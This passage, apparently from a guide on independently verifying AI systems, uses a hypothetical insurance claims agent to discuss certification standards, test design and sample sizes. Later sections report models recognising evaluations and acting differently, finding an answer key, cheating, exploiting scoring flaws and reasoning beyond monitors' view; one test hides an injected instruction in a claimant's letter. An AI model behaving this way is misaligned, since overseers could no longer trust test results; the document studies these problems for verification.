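The MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a single sensor indicated that it was too high. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail each time it activated, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

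An international panel of aviation regulators found in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, so its staff never had a complete account of the system. A 2020 report by the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Several authorized representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

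The committee also obtained a 2016 survey of Boeing's representatives. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

In IEEE's terms, the representatives had little managerial or financial independence, because Boeing set their pay and controlled their careers. Their technical independence was also doubtful if they accepted the four-second assumption. The problem extended to the FAA itself, where the same committee found that managers had overruled their own specialists on another safety question about the MAX after Boeing objected. A panel appointed by the Transportation Secretary was more favourable, concluding in January 2020 that delegation was an effective way to certify aircraft. Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, and a regulator that did all the work itself would need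 thousands more staff.

Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers but tried to protect the employees who do it. A December 2020 law requires the FAA to approve each new member of a manufacturer's certification unit and to assign its own advisers to the unit's members. The law also bans managers from interfering with the members' work. Before the FAA delegates a decision about a critical feature, it must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

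Boeing reorganised its unit to keep members further from the managers of aircraft programmes. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law found that this had reduced the opportunities for interference, but that Boeing could still retaliate through members' salaries and their ranking for unpaid leave. An insurer that lets its own staff verify the claims agent could ask who sets those employees' pay and whether they can take a finding to the board without their manager's permission.

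In 2019, the FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the certificate that each finished MAX needs before delivery. Since September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA have issued the certificates in alternating weeks. This frees FAA inspectors for other work and lets the FAA check whether Boeing finds as many problems in its weeks as the FAA does in its own.

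## The standard a system is verified against

A verifier's findings can be no more precise than the standard it checks against, however independent the verifier is. If the specification for the claims agent said only that "the agent must be under human oversight", one verifier might pass the agent because it has a stop button, while another might fail it because nobody watches the screen after 10 p.m. Both could defend their decisions, and the insurer would have learned little about the agent.

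Laws are often this vague. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*, requires builders to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. High-risk systems include those that set health-insurance prices, but probably not an agent that pays food-spoilage claims. Before anyone can verify that a system meets the oversight requirement, someone has to decide what would count as failing it.

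### From "human oversight" to a testable requirement

The adviser's fourth control, that staff can stop the agent within ten seconds, is more specific. But it doesn't say which staff, when the clock starts or whether queued payments count. A testable version has five parts:

| Part | Requirement for the stop control |
|---|---|
| Condition | Any clerk or supervisor on duty presses the stop button while the agent is making payments. |
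| Measurable limit | No payment leaves the insurer's account more than ten seconds after the press. |
| Confidence level | The test shows with 95% confidence that at least 95% of stops meet the limit. |
| Operating environment | Staff use the version that will go live, on their usual computers, on day and night shifts, at a storm-day load of one payment a second. |
| Pass rule | All 59 test stops meet the limit. One miss is a non-conformity. |

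The number 59 comes from the confidence level, because a button that failed one time in 20 would pass 59 tests in a row less than 5% of the time.

The operating environment matters because a model can behave differently when it has different tools. Fathom, which promotes outside verification of AI, reports in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that OpenAI makes this point in its advice on third-party evaluations. Fathom compares testing a model alone to crash-testing an engine instead of a car.

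The stop requirement covers only part of human oversight. Meeting it doesn't show that staff would notice a reason to press the button, or that they read the claims they approve. To test whether they read the claims, a verifier could slip 50 false ones into the approval queue and require staff to reject at least 45.

Europe's draft standard on human oversight also divides the subject into parts. The contents list of the German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on reaction times, overriding an output, reversing it and moving the system to a safe state. One clause covers tests for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily, and another covers cases where nobody could step in fast enough.

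A precise requirement can still measure the wrong thing. The $5,000 approval threshold is exact, but the fraud ring got past it with claims of $4,900. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

### Tracing each hazard to its evidence

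Engineers use a traceability table to check that each hazard has a control and each control has a test. One for the claims agent might look like this:

| Hazard | Control | Requirement | Test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a large false claim | A person approves payments above $5,000 | Every such payment has an earlier approval from an authorised person | Submit claims for $5,000 and $5,001, and try to reuse an old approval | Payment records matched to approval records |
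| A fraudster redirects a payment | The agent cannot change bank details | The payment system refuses any such change from the agent's login | Hide an instruction to change the details in a claimant's letter, then send the change directly from the agent's login | Refusals in the payment system's log, and the unchanged details |
| Nobody can explain a wrong payment | The system logs every action | Each action has a log entry that the agent cannot edit | Compare the log with the records of the other systems the agent uses, and try to delete an entry | The comparison and the failed deletion |
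| The agent keeps paying during an attack | Staff can stop the agent | No payment leaves more than ten seconds after the press | Stop the agent 59 times across both shifts | The bank's payment times |
| Many small false claims add up | None | None | None | None |

The last row shows a gap in the design standard, which the adviser can fix before the software firm writes any code. Reading the table from right to left can reveal a test that serves no requirement or a control whose purpose everyone has forgotten. But the table contains only hazards that somebody thought of. If the adviser had never considered small claims, the last row would not exist and the table would look complete.

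### Four types of standard

| Type | What it fixes | Example for the claims agent | Another AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | A design feature or a step | The agent's login has no permission to change bank details | Under the AI Act, two people must generally confirm a remote biometric identification before the operator acts on it |
| Performance | A measured result | No payment leaves more than ten seconds after a stop | The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, certifies fingerprint and face recognition that wrongly accepts fewer than one stranger in 10,000 |
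| Process | What an organisation does | The software firm reviews fraud risks every quarter | ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to have a process for managing AI risks |
| Outcome | What happens in the world | Fraud through the agent costs less than 0.5% of payouts | Connecticut has authorised a pilot in which the state sets safety outcomes and private verifiers check products against them |

A verifier can check a prescriptive rule quickly, sometimes by reading a settings page, but the rule may block a better design. A performance standard leaves the builder free to choose the design, but the less the test resembles real use, the less reliable the result. Process standards are useful when nobody knows what number to require, but a careful process can still produce a bad product.

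Outcome standards come closest to what people care about, but they are slow to check. The insurer may need a year of claims to learn what fraud costs, and even then a low figure could be luck. Waiting for results is useless for a harm that might happen once in a century. A sensible specification for the claims agent would therefore combine a prescriptive rule for bank details, a performance limit for the stop button and an outcome target for fraud.

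### ISO/IEC 42001 and UL 4600

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for how a company manages its AI work. According to *March 2026* (2026), a summary by the standards reseller iTeh, the standard requires senior managers to set an AI policy and measurable objectives, and the company to have processes for identifying and managing risks. A certifier would ask the software firm for its risk procedure and for records showing that staff followed it.

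The requirements apply to the organisation, so the certificate names it. The certificate gives the insurer some reason to expect orderly records and a named person in charge, but the agent itself still needs testing.

UL 4600, a US standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, requires a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The standard lists what the argument has to cover but does not prescribe a design or set a maximum number of crashes per mile. An independent assessor then judges whether the argument is complete and convincing.

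A safety case for the claims agent might go like this:

1. **Claim:** fraud through the agent will cost less than $100,000 a year.
2. **Argument:** a person checks every large payment, and small payments cannot add up to much.
3. **Evidence:** the approval tests and the insurer's past fraud records.

An assessor could question the argument that small payments can't add up to a large loss. That argument fails because the fraud ring's forty claims cost $196,000. Under the safety case, the builder has to defend the claim that its controls are enough, so the assessor also checks whether they are adequate.

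A builder may start from the conclusion it wants and collect evidence for it. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire risk, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe. The review also criticised the independent adviser, QinetiQ, for approving the work without proper scrutiny.

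### Europe's unfinished standards

The EU wants harmonised standards to turn the AI Act's broad requirements into technical detail. If a builder follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding requirements unless they can prove otherwise, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to cover ten areas, including risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity.

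The Commission made its first request in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Only one harmonised standard was ready when that briefing was updated in October 2026. Partly because of these delays, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

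The finished standard, EN 18286, covers a builder's quality management system. The draft failed its first vote and attracted 1,288 comments by the end of January 2026, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. Digital Policy Alert reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on July 12 and that it took effect as a harmonised standard on October 14.

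EN 18286 is a process standard, like ISO/IEC 42001, so a verifier cannot use it to determine how quickly staff must be able to stop an agent. The EU does not intend to harmonise ISO/IEC 42001 itself because, according to the Commission, that standard's goals and definitions differ from the Act's. A company that already uses ISO/IEC 42001 need not start again, since BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* describes a mapping between the Act's duties and an existing management system.

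The standards a verifier would need for the system itself are still drafts. Germany's public consultation on human oversight ended on October 7, according to DIN, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives November 11 as the end of the consultation on risk management. iTeh's *prEN 18282* lists a publication date of January 12, 2027 for the cybersecurity standard, and iTeh's *prEN 18229-1* lists May 30, 2027 for the logging standard. Given the missed deadlines, these dates may slip too.

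Until then, a verifier can check the builder's organisation against EN 18286 and the system against a project specification. Whoever writes the specification can start from the Act's text and borrow from the drafts. But CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft on risk, warns that it may change without notice and that nobody should refer to it as a European Standard. A verifier that relies on a draft should state its date and that meeting it brings no presumption of conformity.

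A standard may be published before every objection is settled. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 that a draft with enough support in the first vote could skip the final one, and that they would address comments from the first vote in the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A verifier could therefore be checking systems against a standard with known faults.

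Outsiders also have trouble seeing who shaped the text, because ongoing projects are confidential. On November 27, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the drafting process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A company that helps write a standard may favour its own product, just as the adviser that sells approval software may.

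### When the builder writes the standard

By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It points developers to a voluntary code of practice instead. Under the code, developers of the most capable models write their own Safety and Security Frameworks, which explain how they will assess and limit severe risks.

*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department, examines the part of the code that requires developers to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Developers must describe the assignment in their frameworks and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report includes a detailed checklist for assigning these responsibilities,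 so a verifier doesn't have to rely only on the developer's own description.

Developers who write their own frameworks often learn of new risks first, and they can revise a framework in weeks. But they can also revise it in their own favour. In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said that it would announce any such change, and that it would first make its own assessment of whether the change would meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

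A company can also conform fully to a weak framework. Suppose a developer promises to test each model for help with biological weapons and to have a committee review the results before release. The model turns out to be very helpful, the committee reads the results, and the developer releases it anyway. A verifier should report two findings:

- **Conformance:** the developer ran the test, and the committee reviewed the results before release.
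- **Adequacy:** the framework names no result that would stop a release, so following it does not limit the risk.

As with the adviser's specification, the second finding should come from someone who did not help write the framework.

Official standards can also leave builders to decide how much risk is acceptable. The EU's draft standard on risk management requires builders to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". An annex covers the evidence for such criteria, so a builder shouldn't just pick a convenient number. Even so, one builder might accept $10,000 of fraud a year and another $1 million, and both could conform.

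### Who should set the safety level?

Government could set the level of safety that AI systems must reach, or it could set only the methods for auditing them. Fathom wants government to set outcomes and licensed private verifiers to check them. According to Fathom, Anthropic also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, to set safety outcomes, and a bipartisan draft bill that two members of Congress released in June 2026 would give CAISI the same role. OpenAI would have CAISI set only the audit methodology. Fathom calls OpenAI's version the weakest, though it is comparing the proposals with a model it has spent two years developing.

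One claims agent might pay 1% of false claims and another 8%. A rule about methods would make both builders measure this rate in the same way, but both could then call their agents safe. Under an outcome rule with a limit of 2%, the second agent would fail. Fathom argues that only an outcome standard settles what "safe enough" means.

The argument for setting only methods is that government may not know what limit to choose. The Center for Democracy and Technology finds little agreement about the key risks from AI or how they might arise. Common methods would at least make results comparable, and lawmakers could use them to set limits later. An overly lenient limit could also give developers an excuse not to do better.

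Outcomes are also harder to verify for the worst risks. A verifier cannot count the pandemics a model causes, so it has to measure a stand-in, such as how much the model helps novices with laboratory work. The choice of stand-in largely determines what the outcome standard means in practice, so government would have to approve the method of measurement as well as the limit.

Who bears the harm seems a reasonable guide to who should set the acceptable level of risk. An insurer pays for most of its own fraud losses, so it has good reason to choose a sensible limit. A developer would bear only a tiny share of the harm from a pandemic, so it is a poor choice to decide how much of that risk is acceptable.

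### Do fixed standards age too fast?

Critics of fixed standards say that AI changes faster than committees can write, and Europe's experience supports them. When the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, most people knew language models as chatbots. The two bodies adopted the first standard 38 months later. By then, insurers had AI agents working on claims. Fathom quotes Owen Larter of Google DeepMind, who wants "a fluid, dynamic, standards-based approach to governance".

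The usual reply is to fix the required outcome and let the test methods change. A rule that the agent may pay no more than 1% of false claims could stay in force for years, while verifiers replace their test claims every few months as fraudsters invent new tricks. If the rule listed the test claims, it would be out of date almost immediately, and builders could train their agents to recognise those claims.

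Verifying a system against a standard works only if the standard describes the outcome in terms of the harm itself. Suppose a standard allows ten seconds for a payment agent to stop. An agent that makes one payment a second, each of up to $5,000, could send out $50,000 in unapproved payments in that time. A later version that makes 20 payments a second could send out $1 million and still meet the standard. A $50,000 limit on the total sent after someone presses the stop button would apply to both versions, whatever their speed.

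Changing the test methods can also weaken the standard, even if the required outcome stays the same. If the builder could replace a hard set of false claims with an easier one, the 1% limit would become easier to meet each year. The standard-setter could instead control the changes and have verifiers run the old and new tests side by side once, to see whether a better score comes from a better agent or an easier test.

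## How a built AI system is verified, step by step

Suppose the software firm has finished the claims agent, and the insurer wants it to start paying home-insurance claims next month. The verifier works through nine steps.

| Step | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the scope | The design standard and the insurer's plans | A list of what the verifier will and won't check | The list omits a route that payments can take |
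| 2. Identify the version | The system as installed | A record of its model, prompts, tools, permissions and settings | Somebody changes the model during testing |
| 3. Review the design | Design documents and interviews | A list of weak points | The verifier talks only to engineers |
| 4. Compare the system with the design | The documents and the record from step 2 | A list of differences | The verifier accepts screenshots |
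| 5. Choose the tests | The requirements, hazards and weak points | Tests with pass rules | The builder has already seen the tests |
| 6. Run the tests | The tests and the operating environment | Results and logs | The test set-up differs from the live one |
| 7. Grade the non-conformities | The failed tests and the differences from step 4 | A list in order of severity | The builder bargains the grades down |
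| 8. Report | All the evidence so far | A finding on each requirement | A summary drops the limits |
| 9. Retest | The repaired version | Updated findings | The verifier repeats only the test that failed |

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, recommends a similar order for the testing itself. The last step in its guidance is to debug the evaluation, because a faulty test can fail a sound system or pass a broken one.

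### Scope and version

The verifier and the insurer agree to check the four controls for claims that arrive through the insurer's website. They exclude health claims, the bank's own systems and whether the controls are adequate. A scope like this can easily miss a payment route. If call-centre staff enter telephone claims in an older program that doesn't require approval, the agent could pass while unapproved payments go out through that program. The verifier should therefore start by asking the payments team to list every way a claimant can be paid.

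It then records exactly what "the claims agent" consists of:

- the model, with its exact version number
- the prompts, each with a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anybody edits the file
- the tools, such as email and the payment system
- the permissions of every login the agent uses
- the settings, such as how long the model may reason and how often it may retry.

The software firm may have set the agent to use its supplier's latest model. If the supplier updates the model during testing, the verifier's results will come from two different systems. The verifier can't fingerprint a model that runs on the supplier's computers, so it has to trust the supplier's version number. But it can fingerprint the prompts and settings before and after testing, and discard the results if the fingerprints differ.

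### Reviewing the design and the system as built

In the software firm's design, supervisors approve large payments by email, and the agent reads their replies before it releases the money. This control depends on how well a language model reads email. The payment system enforces the bank-details control by refusing any change from the agent's login, whatever the model outputs. A few direct attempts are enough to test that refusal, since simple software rules give the same result each time, but measuring how often the agent mistakes a casual reply for an approval may take thousands of emails.

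Documents rarely describe everything people do, so the verifier also interviews the people involved. Kim and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, built their assurance framework largely around interviews. An assessor finds a named person for each of six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities. A matrix sets these roles against the stages of a system's life, from deciding whether to use AI at all to monitoring the system after launch. Kim and colleagues left the cells blank because responsibilities differ between projects.

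The assessor asks each person about their part in each stage and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then uses a rubric to grade both the process and its outcomes, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The whole system receives one of four final grades. The lowest means that the assessor did not have enough access to judge, so a builder can't earn a better grade by withholding evidence.

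Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems. The first tagged business documents for a large private firm, which had already abandoned the system. Interviews with four employees revealed that managers had pushed for an AI project despite little evidence that it was feasible, and that the team had not properly consulted the intended users. The second system, which was still in testing, helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. Three of the seven people interviewed there had each served as designer, developer and deployer. Because the framework makes deployers responsible for validating the model, those three could check their own work.

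A test of the software would probably have missed these problems. But the trials can't show whether the framework's grades are accurate, because Kim and colleagues collected no data on how well either system performed. The six outside experts who commented on the framework had seen only a ten-minute presentation of it. Most were favourable, but one could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. PwC, which sells AI assurance, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the research. Under the framework, assessors also recommend improvements and check them on later visits, which creates a self-review threat.

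After the review, the verifier compares the system with its design. The verifier exports the permissions itself and finds a second login, left over from development, that can edit payees' bank details. This login isn't in the design documents, and a screenshot from the software firm would have shown only the official one.

### Tests the builder has not seen

A builder who knows the tests can tune an agent to them, so OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a guide for outside testers of advanced models, recommends private or newly written tasks where possible. An agent can also find the answers to a test that its builder never tuned it for. In an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was taking a published test of web research, found the answer key and used it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt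 and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a case where the ability being tested also let the model defeat the test.

For the approval control, the verifier draws email threads at random from last year's correspondence about large claims. It keeps only threads in which no supervisor approved the payment, so the agent should hold the money every time. An experienced claims handler checks the threads before the test, because the verifier would otherwise miss some approvals and count correct payments as failures. If the agent runs on the software firm's servers, engineers there can read the threads in the logs, so the verifier will need new ones for any retest.

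### How many tests are enough?

Suppose the agent wrongly releases a share p of these payments. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound is about 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the verifier needs 2,995 trials without a failure, or about 4,740 if one failure occurs.

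The verifier must choose one of these plans before it starts. If it could run 2,995 trials and extend the test to 4,740 after seeing one failure, an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have about a 7.6% chance of passing, instead of 5%, because it would get two opportunities to pass. The zero-failure plan can also reject good agents. One that fails only once in 10,000 trials, on average, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995.

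Even a system that passes can make mistakes. If the insurer handles 2,000 large claims a month, each with one email exchange like those in the test, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 24 unapproved payments a year.

The calculation assumes independent trials. A verifier might save time by taking 30 threads and changing the names and amounts to make 100 versions of each. If the agent misreads one version of a thread, it will probably misread others. The formula that reduced Kohli's nine AI judges to about two votes gives a rough correction. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions, each set of 100 is equivalent to 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about two independent trials. The 3,000 trials then count as about 59, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 5%.

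The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose supervisors dictated 30 of 3,000 replies on their phones, and the agent read all 30 correctly. For dictated replies alone, the upper bound is about 10%. If supervisors dictate 40% of their replies after a hailstorm, the agent could wrongly release about 4% of these payments without contradicting the test.

Fraudsters undermine the calculation further because they don't choose emails at random. If one forged reply in 1,000 fools the agent, somebody who tries 1,000 different forgeries has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then reuse it on other claims. OpenAI describes a similar result from a test of its GPT-5.5 model by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. Expert testers found a single attack pattern that got past the model's safeguards across the malicious cyber requests in the test.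 For deliberate attacks, a failure rate from random trials would be misleading, so a verifier should report how skilled its testers were, how long they spent and how far they got.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Random trials measure how often a failure happens, but they don't count the distinct faults in a system. For that, the verifier can have two teams search the agent separately. Suppose Team A finds 20 faults, Team B finds 15, and 10 faults are on both lists. Team B found half of Team A's faults. If it also found half of all the faults in the agent, its 15 imply a total of 30:

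estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

The two lists contain 25 different faults, so about five remain undiscovered.

Shared error makes this estimate too low. Suppose the agent has 40 faults, and Team A has found 20 of them and Team B has found 15. If their searches were independent, they would have about 20 × 15 / 40 = 7.5 faults in common. But both teams have the same training and concentrate on the email system, so they have 10 in common. Dividing by this larger overlap gives an estimate of 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 faults instead of 40. The teams have found 25 different faults between them, so the verifier believes that five remain when there are 15.

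The verifier can't detect this mistake from the counts alone, because they are the same whether the agent has 30 faults or 40. It helps if the teams use different methods. For example, one might read the code while the other attacks the running system. But the verifier shouldn't give the teams different parts of the agent to search, because they would then find few faults in common and the estimate would be too high.

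### Why the software around a model changes the result

A verifier can choose good tests and still run them on the wrong system. OpenAI uses the word "harness" for the prompts, tools, memory and control software through which a model works. A harness that saves progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a long task that it never finishes in a simpler one. Results also depend on how many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) the model is allowed to use. When UK AISI raised the limit in a simulated hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%. It was still rising at the higher limit, so the score didn't show the most the model could do.

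The harness can also introduce faults that a test of the model alone would miss. In a plain chat window, the claims agent's model may correctly explain that "looks fine, thanks" is not an approval. But suppose a program in the live system shortens long email threads before the model reads them, and turns that reply into "supervisor: fine". The agent then releases the money.

OpenAI matches the set-up to the claim that an evaluator wants to support:

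- To show what a system is capable of, the evaluator should give it the tools and budget that a capable user would.
- To compare systems, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same.
- To show that safeguards work, the evaluator should try the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could make.

Verifying the claims agent mostly means testing its safeguards, so the verifier needs the harness the insurer will use and a well-equipped attacker.

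OpenAI also wants evaluators to check whether a score measures what it is supposed to measure. A model may refuse a task it could have done, a missing file may make a test impossible to pass, or a model may exploit a flaw in the scoring. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After people reviewed the successes and METR excluded those that relied on scoring flaws, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

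OpenAI asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent. This is sound advice if customers will use Codex, but it comes from a builder explaining how others should test its products. A verifier should also repeat some tests with its own tools, to guard against sharing the errors in the builder's tests.

Realistic tests can also cause real harm. OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed the public internet during outside evaluations of their hacking abilities, which were run with weaker safeguards than in ordinary use. In one case, UK AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could work more like real attackers. The claims agent's verifier should use a copy of the payment system that sends money only to a test bank, and list every difference between the copy and the live system.

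### Grading, reporting and retesting

In 2,995 trials, the agent releases one payment without approval, after a supervisor writes "looks fine, thanks" about something else. With one failure, the verifier can show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 630, so the agent fails the approval requirement.

The software firm may argue that one mistake in 2,995 is minor. The verifier can counter this more easily if it defined the grades before testing. It might call a non-conformity critical if money could leave the insurer or go to the wrong person, major if a control works but leaves no reliable record, and minor otherwise. The misread email and the leftover login are both critical. A log that omits some of the agent's actions would be major, and one that shows the wrong time zone would be minor.

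The report then gives a separate finding on each requirement, with the number of trials and the conditions. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, METR (2026) lists the versions and materials that OpenAI supplied, discloses that OpenAI had to approve the text, and warns that one result depended heavily on METR's own choices in handling the data. If a client summarizes such a report only as "independently verified", readers lose the information they need to judge it.

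The software firm repairs the approval control by changing the prompt so that the agent accepts only replies containing the claim number and the word "approve". It also deletes the leftover login. The verifier then draws 2,995 new threads, because repeating only the email that failed would show only that the firm had fixed that email. It counts from zero because the earlier trials tested a different version. At 20 seconds each, the new trials take about 17 hours. The verifier also checks whether the new prompt has broken anything else, for example by making the agent ignore genuine approvals.

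### When a model recognises the test

A test in which the new version makes no mistakes is good evidence about live claims only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary work. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that advanced models can often tell when someone is evaluating them. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs of this recognition in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding test, but in under 1% of real conversations from users who had opted in.

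Some models behave better when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its written reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% when it didn't. In a quick experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same statement barely changed the behaviour of the earlier Fable 5.1.

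OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a difference in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test did. Stating the correct purpose and stating a wrong one shifted results in opposite directions. The effect of stating a purpose may also explain the Fable 5.2 result, because the model learned from the added line that the benchmark measured its behaviour.

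A verifier therefore can't correct its results by assuming that agents always behave better in tests, and running more of the same tests doesn't help. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that a verifier can't tell from an average score whether an agent behaves differently when a trial looks like a test. Suppose half the trials look like tests and half look like ordinary work. An agent that behaves well in all of the first half and none of the second scores 50%, and so does an agent that behaves well half the time in both.

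In the worked example, a model schemes, or secretly pursues its own aims, in 5% of tests, and the limit is 10%. If it schemes 20 percentage points more often in real use, the true rate is 25%, well over the limit it appeared to meet. If the claims agent makes an unapproved payment in a test, the verifier still knows that it can make one. But the verifier can't infer from tests alone that the agent rarely does so in real use.

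The usual remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. The verifier can replay real emails at their original pace and use Li and colleagues' software to measure how easily a model identifies the replay as a test. It can also compare the test results with the agent's first weeks of live claims, if the insurer shares them.

Developers have published more about how often models recognise tests than about how this affects the models' behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic said little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, adds that safety claims based on benchmarks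 can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

### When a model reasons without showing it

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a verifier can read it for signs that the model has recognised a test or is hiding something. OpenAI reports that Apollo, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose. The model still answered correctly, which would have been reassuring on its own, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

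This source of evidence is getting weaker. UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). The limit for models it had tested earlier was about six minutes. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems could become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. By December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

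If the claims agent holds a payment and writes "no approval found", the verifier therefore can't be sure this was its reason. The agent may have held the payment because it suspected a test. OpenAI's guidance is not meant to settle how outsiders should test what a model is inclined to do.

Controls outside the model avoid much of this difficulty. The payment system blocks changes to bank details whether or not the agent suspects a test. If supervisors approved payments with a button in that system instead of by email, the verifier could test the button directly, and payments would no longer depend on how the agent interpreted a casual reply.

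### A sample finding

The insurer keeps approval by email for now. The verifier's finding on that control might look like this:

| Part | Requirement 1: a person approves every payment above $5,000 |
|---|---|
| Scope | The finding covers home-insurance claims from the insurer's website. It does not cover telephone claims or whether $5,000 is a safe threshold. |
| Version | The verifier tested version 3.2.1 from October 5 to 16, 2026. An annex lists the model, prompts, tools, permissions and settings. |
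| Evidence | Version 3.2 released one unapproved payment in 2,995 trials. After the repair, version 3.2.1 released none in 2,995 new trials. Two testers also spent five days forging approvals, without success. |
| Result | Version 3.2.1 meets the agreed pass rule of no failures in 2,995 trials. |
| Confidence | The verifier has 95% confidence that the agent wrongly releases fewer than 1 in 1,000 payments when emails resemble last year's. It gives no failure rate for deliberate attacks. |
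| Limits | Only 30 trials used dictated replies. Nobody tested an attack from a supervisor's hijacked email account. The agent may have recognised the tests. A change to anything in the annex could make this finding out of date. |

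## What the verifier may see and whom it may tell

A verifier with no stake in the result still depends on the builder if the builder controls the evidence. Suppose the claims agent made 10,000 payments above $5,000 last quarter, and 100 of them, all made at night, had no approval. If the verifier draws 300 payments at random from the bank's records, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100. If the software firm picks 300 payments from the day shift, the verifier will find none and will honestly report that every payment it saw had an approval.

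### The breast implants that passed inspection

For years, the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. EU law required a check by a notified body, an organisation that a member state designates to assess products. PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017). TÜV Rheinland is a separate company from TÜV SÜD, which certified the Brumadinho dam.

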